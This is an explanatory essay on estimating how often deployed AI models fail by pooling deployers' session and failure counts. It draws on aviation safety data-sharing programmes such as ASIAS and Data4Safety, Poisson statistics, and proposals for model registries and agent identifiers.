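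Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake, such as reading micrograms as milligrams, once every 100,000 sessions. Forty customers use it for 20,000 sessions each. Each customer should expect 0.2 such mistakes (20,000 / 100,000), and the forty together should expect 8.

The actual number varies by chance. If every session has the same small probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the number of failures in *n* sessions closely follows the Poisson distribution:

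P(k failures) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ = np is the expected number of failures. For one customer, λ is 0.2, so

P(0) = e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.81873

P(1) = 0.2 × e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.16375

P(2 or more) = 1 − 0.81873 − 0.16375 ≈ 0.0175

The second failure matters because people easily dismiss a single odd result. A given customer has a 98.25% chance of seeing the mistake no more than once. The chance that this is true of all forty is

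0.98248⁴⁰ ≈ 0.49

There is a 49% chance that no customer sees the mistake twice. On average, about 33 of the 40 customers would never see it.

In the pooled records, the expected number of failures (λ) is 8, and the chance of finding fewer than two is 0.3%. An analyst who found eight could estimate the rate at 1 in 100,000 sessions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 51,000. A customer with one failure in its own 20,000 sessions would estimate a rate five times too high, and a customer with none might conclude that the model never makes this mistake.

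The calculation assumes that all customers have the same failure rate and that somebody notices and records every failure. Neither is likely. Suppose the mistake happens only with a drug that two of the forty customers prescribe. Those two would have all eight expected failures, at a rate of 1 in 5,000. Each would have a 91% chance of seeing the mistake at least twice without any pool, and the pooled average would badly understate their risk, so an analyst must be able to break the totals down. If staff notice only one failure in four, the pool would receive an average of two reports instead of eight, and the chance of getting at least two would fall to 59%.

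NBAA, the American business aviation association, makes the same case to small-fleet operators, many of which fly too little to learn their risks from their own data.

### How American airlines pool their data

The US Federal Aviation Administration and the airlines launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007. Seven airlines signed up at the start, according to ASIAS. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Airlines contribute flight recorder data and voluntary safety reports from their staff, and the programme adds radar, weather and airport data.

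The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the confidential data. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) describes the safeguards. Each participant signs a memorandum with MITRE that sets rules for storing, using and passing on the data. Airlines remove anything that identifies the crew or the company before they submit their data, though according to the NTSB's more recent account, MITRE removes it. An executive board, with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, must approve every analysis.

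An airline can compare its figures with the combined figures of similar airlines, but it can't look up a particular competitor. Participants can also request new analyses. One early study began with reports of false or overcautious terrain warnings in Northern California, and analysts used its findings to locate other places where crews received many such warnings. A single airline would have struggled to tell whether its crews, its aircraft or the location caused the problem. In Denver, the programme's analysis led to an approach path angled three degrees to one side, which reduces collision alerts between aircraft landing on parallel runways.

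Contributors share their data in return for a promise that others will use it only to improve safety. The FAA kept even its own inspectors away from the confidential part. In 2013, only about 70 accounts at the agency had access to it. Yet 74% of the surveyed inspectors and analysts who knew the system thought national trends would help them supervise airlines. According to The Washington Times (2013), an FAA official replied that airlines would not hand over the information without secrecy.

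Even this pool had large gaps. In 2013 its members accounted for 95% of American airline operations, but the pool had flight-recorder data for only about 41%. Some airlines had no monitoring programme, and some older aircraft lacked the equipment. One airline collected only 60% to 75% of the data its aircraft generated each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest.

### Data4Safety in Europe

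The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) runs a similar voluntary programme called Data4Safety. According to EASA's *2024* (2024), the founding members included six airlines, three national authorities, Airbus and Boeing. Organisations representing pilots and air traffic controllers have also joined. A manufacturer can therefore learn from the pooled data without controlling it, which would also be a reasonable role for an AI developer.

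An outside organisation, chosen by EASA and supervised by a panel of members, collects and protects the data. Members can use "blind benchmarking" to compare themselves with others whose identities they don't know. Slides from an EASA briefing list further protections, including encryption, storage in Frankfurt under German law, and a "rule of three" for displaying results. The rule presumably means that at least three organisations must contribute to any figure. With only two, each could subtract its own number from the total to find the other's.

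EASA reports that its Data4Safety programme began with a feasibility study in 2015 and that the main platforms entered service in mid-2024. This took nine years even though European airlines already had flight recorders and a legal duty to analyse the data, and most organisations that use AI have no equivalent of either.

### The collision near Washington

In January 2025 a US Army helicopter collided with an airliner that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The NTSB later examined what the available data could have revealed. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport 15,214 times. That was 1.6% of 944,179 commercial operations.

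These figures came from ASIAS analysts, so the pool had the data. But nobody routinely added up such encounters before the crash, and the airline involved had not identified an increased risk of hitting a helicopter there.

A more familiar statistic would not have revealed the danger. Airliners have a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Near Reagan National it did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. But the system gives no such instructions below about 900 feet, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The rate had a sound denominator, but its numerator left out the most dangerous encounters. An AI pool that counted only refusals and error messages would similarly miss invented answers.

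Defense Department policy required the Army to monitor flight data from its helicopters, but the programme had no funding and the Army didn't do it. Most helicopter operators also didn't know that they had set off alerts in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. A pool of AI users could have the same problem if its member hospitals recorded mistakes caused by an app company outside the pool. Someone would have to be responsible for telling that company.

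The NTSB recommended a single objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved. In February 2026 its chairwoman told senators that the FAA still had not produced the definition, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* (2026).

Fast reporting would matter even more in AI than in aviation. The airline involved in the collision reported waiting three to six months for its data to appear in the ASIAS dashboards. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about six months of each other, so with a similar delay, customers would often learn a model's failure rate only after moving to its successor.

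### Why incident databases cannot give rates

Several public databases already collect reports of harm from AI, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Participation is voluntary and the databases don't work together, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out. But even a single compulsory database would not show how often a model fails, because the number of reports depends on three things:

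reports = sessions × failure rate × share of failures reported

Comparing two assistants' failure rates from incident reports requires knowing how many sessions each handled and what share of failures users report. Suppose a database contains 30 reports about assistant A, which handled 300 million sessions, and 10 about assistant B, which handled 20 million. A has one report per 10 million sessions and B has one per 2 million, so B's report rate is five times higher. But if B's users are lawyers who report half of its failures, while A's users report one in a hundred, the true totals are 3,000 failures for A and 20 for B, and A fails ten times as often per session.

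Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If reports double in a year while the number of sessions triples, reports per session fall by a third, but a newspaper could still accurately say that incidents had doubled.

The Washington data give some idea of how much voluntary reports leave out. Pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near the airport. Aircraft recorders captured an average of 111 traffic alerts caused by helicopters every month, or roughly 75 alerts for each report. Most of those alerts were probably not close calls, so this ratio doesn't measure the share of close calls that pilots failed to report. But anyone who relied on the reports alone would have had little record of how often aeroplanes and helicopters flew near each other.

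Incident databases are still useful for showing that a particular kind of failure can happen. A hospital that reads about a mistake with micrograms knows what to search for in its own records. If other hospitals run the same search and count their sessions, they can calculate how often the mistake occurs.

### Who could do this for AI

No organisation publishes the total use of all models, so nobody can reliably estimate what share of it each candidate would cover. The kinds of use each candidate could count are clearer.

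| Candidate | What it could count | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use on its own platforms; totals from hosts that report to it | Other developers' models, private copies of open weights, most outcomes |
| Cloud host | Requests to every model it runs for customers | Other clouds, customers' own hardware, most outcomes |
| Router | Tokens for every model its customers request through it | Requests sent directly to a developer or cloud |
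| Model hub | Downloads and published derivatives | Actual use |
| Government | Whatever it can require companies to report, plus surveys | Use in other countries, illegal use, anything nobody records |
| Independent pool | Members' totals, whichever route they use | Organisations that don't join, and criminals |

The developer of a closed model could probably count nearly all of its use. Even where a cloud company runs the model, the developer presumably gets sales figures because it earns money from those sales. But the developer is a poor choice to run a pool, since it would be measuring its own product's failures. A developer that looked hard for mistakes would publish a worse figure than a rival that didn't.

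Cloud companies host many developers' models, including open-weight ones, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft could together count a great deal of business use. But they also sell their own models, so other developers might not trust them with figures on failures. Their contracts also restrict what they may do with customers' text. When a customer rents a machine and installs a model on it, the cloud company may not know which model it is.

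A router's traffic is too unusual to represent everyone else's, and a hub such as Hugging Face has no record of how people use a model after downloading it. Routers and hubs would be more useful in helping others monitor models. For instance, a hub could give every published file a fingerprint, so that two hospitals could tell whether they were running exactly the same version.

Governments have little usage data of their own, but they can demand it. Stein and colleagues point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer surveys. A compulsory survey could reach even an insurer that runs Qwen on its own servers, but it would cover only one country and provide new data only when the government repeated it. The FAA's record at Washington also shows that an agency can have the data and still not act on it.

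Unlike the other options, an independent pool can collect data from deployers that have no developer, host or router in common. A hospital that uses Claude through Bedrock and one that runs Qwen on its own servers could both send it the same kind of monthly total. Hospitals are also the organisations most likely to find out what happened to their patients. Airlines are the natural contributors in aviation for the same reason, which is why a pool of deployers is the most promising approach for AI.

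The pool's main weakness is that its members would be volunteers. Careful organisations are more likely to join, and they may also use AI more carefully, in which case the pooled failure rate would understate the rate among non-members. People who use a model for fraud would not join, so the pool could measure accidental failures but would help little in measuring deliberate misuse. Developers and hosts would still have to monitor their own traffic to measure misuse.

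### What members of a pool would send

Each month, a member hospital could submit the model's name and version, the number of sessions, how many of those sessions someone had checked, and how many failures of each agreed type they had found. It would not need to send conversations. Hospitals that keep their own records under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or that log a local model, would already have much of the data they needed.

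Checking the sessions takes the most work. If each of the forty customers checked a random 5% of its 20,000 sessions, the pool would contain 40,000 checked sessions, and the expected number of failures would be 0.4 instead of 8. Getting back to 8 would take 800 such customers. Software could check every session, but the hospital's own staff would have to read the flagged ones to weed out false alarms.

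Members would also have to agree on what counts as a failure, which is probably the hardest part. A pool could start with mistakes that have a clear test, such as a dose that differs from the one in the source document or a citation to a court case that doesn't exist. It would miss bad advice that two doctors might disagree about.

Pooling different models or versions without labelling them would hide changes. If the forty customers were spread evenly across five versions, each version would have 160,000 sessions and an expected 1.6 failures. That is enough data to notice a version that fails ten times as often as the rest, but not one that fails twice as often.

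The counts reveal little about patients, and a pool could protect patients further by adding random noise to the total. At ε = 1, the noise would typically change the total by about 1.4. That would make little difference, because a count of 8 already varies by chance by about √8 ≈ 2.8, and the noise would raise this only to √(8 + 2) ≈ 3.2.

### Asking companies for figures

In 2024, Stein and colleagues proposed that governments start by requesting a short list of figures, and cited a precedent from another industry for most of them. One of these figures, the total number of users, would help governments decide which systems to study or regulate first. The EU's Digital Services Act already reserves its strictest rules for platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. The precedent for requesting information on what people use AI for is the US Food and Drug Administration, which studies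 how much people use a drug as well as the harm it causes.

Stein and colleagues respond to the objection that such figures would help competitors by arguing that limited publication could encourage useful competition. That may be good for the public, but it is unlikely to persuade a company that loses customers. A better answer for the company is that governments can collect detailed figures and publish only broad ones. Stein and Dunlop give the example of card companies, which regularly send anonymised payment data to the Office for National Statistics for economic research.

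Governments could ask for the data or require it. A voluntary scheme is quicker to set up, but the companies with the most to hide could stay out. According to Stein and Dunlop, AI companies had already declined by 2024 to commit to sharing information voluntarily with public bodies. Some have since published summaries of how people use their models, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that disclosure was still limited in 2026. It lists linking usage data to real-world harm as an unsolved problem and suggests that experts from aviation and cyber security help solve it.

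### Registering models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a confidential register of its most capable AI models. A developer would have to register a model before release and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would describe the model's size, training data, computing power, test results and security, and summarise how the developer monitors it after release. Governments could fine developers that failed to register, and companies that used a frontier model would have to check that it was on the register.

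Developers may worry about paperwork and leaks of trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues respond by keeping the register small, requiring no licence or approval, and letting developers group similar models into families. Grouping models would make the register less useful for tracing failures, since two models in the same family can fail in different ways.

The register would show which models exist, but the proposed entries don't include how much people use them. The EU's register of chemicals is a precedent for adding this. It covers substances that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year, so a company has to know its volumes. An AI register could likewise include the number of tokens each model processes per month. For an open-weight model, that figure would have to come from the large hosts.

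### Identifying agents

An AI agent that books a flight or writes to a shop leaves traces with people who have no contract with its developer. Stein and colleagues suggest that agents carry identifiers so that others know they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable for it.

Identifiers could help count both the failures and the attempts needed to calculate a failure rate. Suppose an airline's website receives 500,000 bookings from agents of a given type, and customers complain that 50 of the bookings were for the wrong date. The airline could calculate a failure rate of at least 1 in 10,000 without the developer's help. Several airlines could then combine their figures.

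An identifier that stayed the same across websites would also let companies track the agent's user. The identifier could name only the type of agent and its version, which would be enough for counting but not for tracing one agent's actions from site to site. Anyone who runs an open-weight agent can remove the identifier or copy another agent's. Websites could refuse agents without a valid identifier, though some would probably accept them for the extra sales.

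### Sharing among developers

Developers can also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A warning about a new jailbreak can help every member, even if nobody knows how much the models are used in total.

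Ordinary failure rates would be harder to share. Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other about their current business, and figures on use by sector are close to sales figures. Usually an independent body collects the numbers and releases only totals, after a delay. This works less well for AI developers than for 45 airlines, because a few companies have most of the market. If three developers contributed to a total, any two could work out the third's figure by sharing their own.

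The independent body could avoid some of this by publishing rates instead of volumes. A developer would learn, for example, that its model invents court cases in 3 of every 10,000 checked legal answers and that the average for all members is 2, without learning how many legal customers anyone has. A competition lawyer would still need to assess whether a particular scheme was legal.

### Money, lawsuits and attackers

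Pooling data requires funding. NBAA explains that the FAA funds ASIAS, so airlines don't have to pay for the central service, though they still pay to collect their own data. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality, citing research on drug companies' studies of their own products. Public funding for the central body would reduce that risk, but it wouldn't pay a small clinic's staff to check sessions, so without further help the pool would mostly cover large organisations.

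A hospital's lawyers may object to sharing its failure counts because they could turn up in a lawsuit. Aviation reporting programs address this by removing names and limiting how others may use the data, and a pool of AI failure data would probably need similar legal protection before many hospitals joined. But Stein and colleagues note that full confidentiality in other industries has set commercial interests against public safety. If a pool found that one triage app missed heart attacks far more often than its competitors, patients would want to know which app it was, and member hospitals might too. The pool could name the product while hiding the names of the hospitals. Aviation programs have to hide the airline's name because its own crew may be at fault, but a hospital that reports a faulty app is usually only the app's customer.

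Attackers could also learn from a pool, especially if it described which prompts got past a model's safeguards. That is a good reason to keep such details out of a public database and give them first to the developer and the companies that host the model. The database could still report how often a model misreads a dose, since knowing the rate doesn't help anyone cause the mistake.

Finally, somebody has to act on what the pool finds. ASIAS passes its findings on commercial aviation to a joint government-industry team, which decides whether airlines or the government should act. An AI pool could send its findings to the developer and set a deadline for a reply. If the model has open weights, the pool could also warn members who run their own copies.
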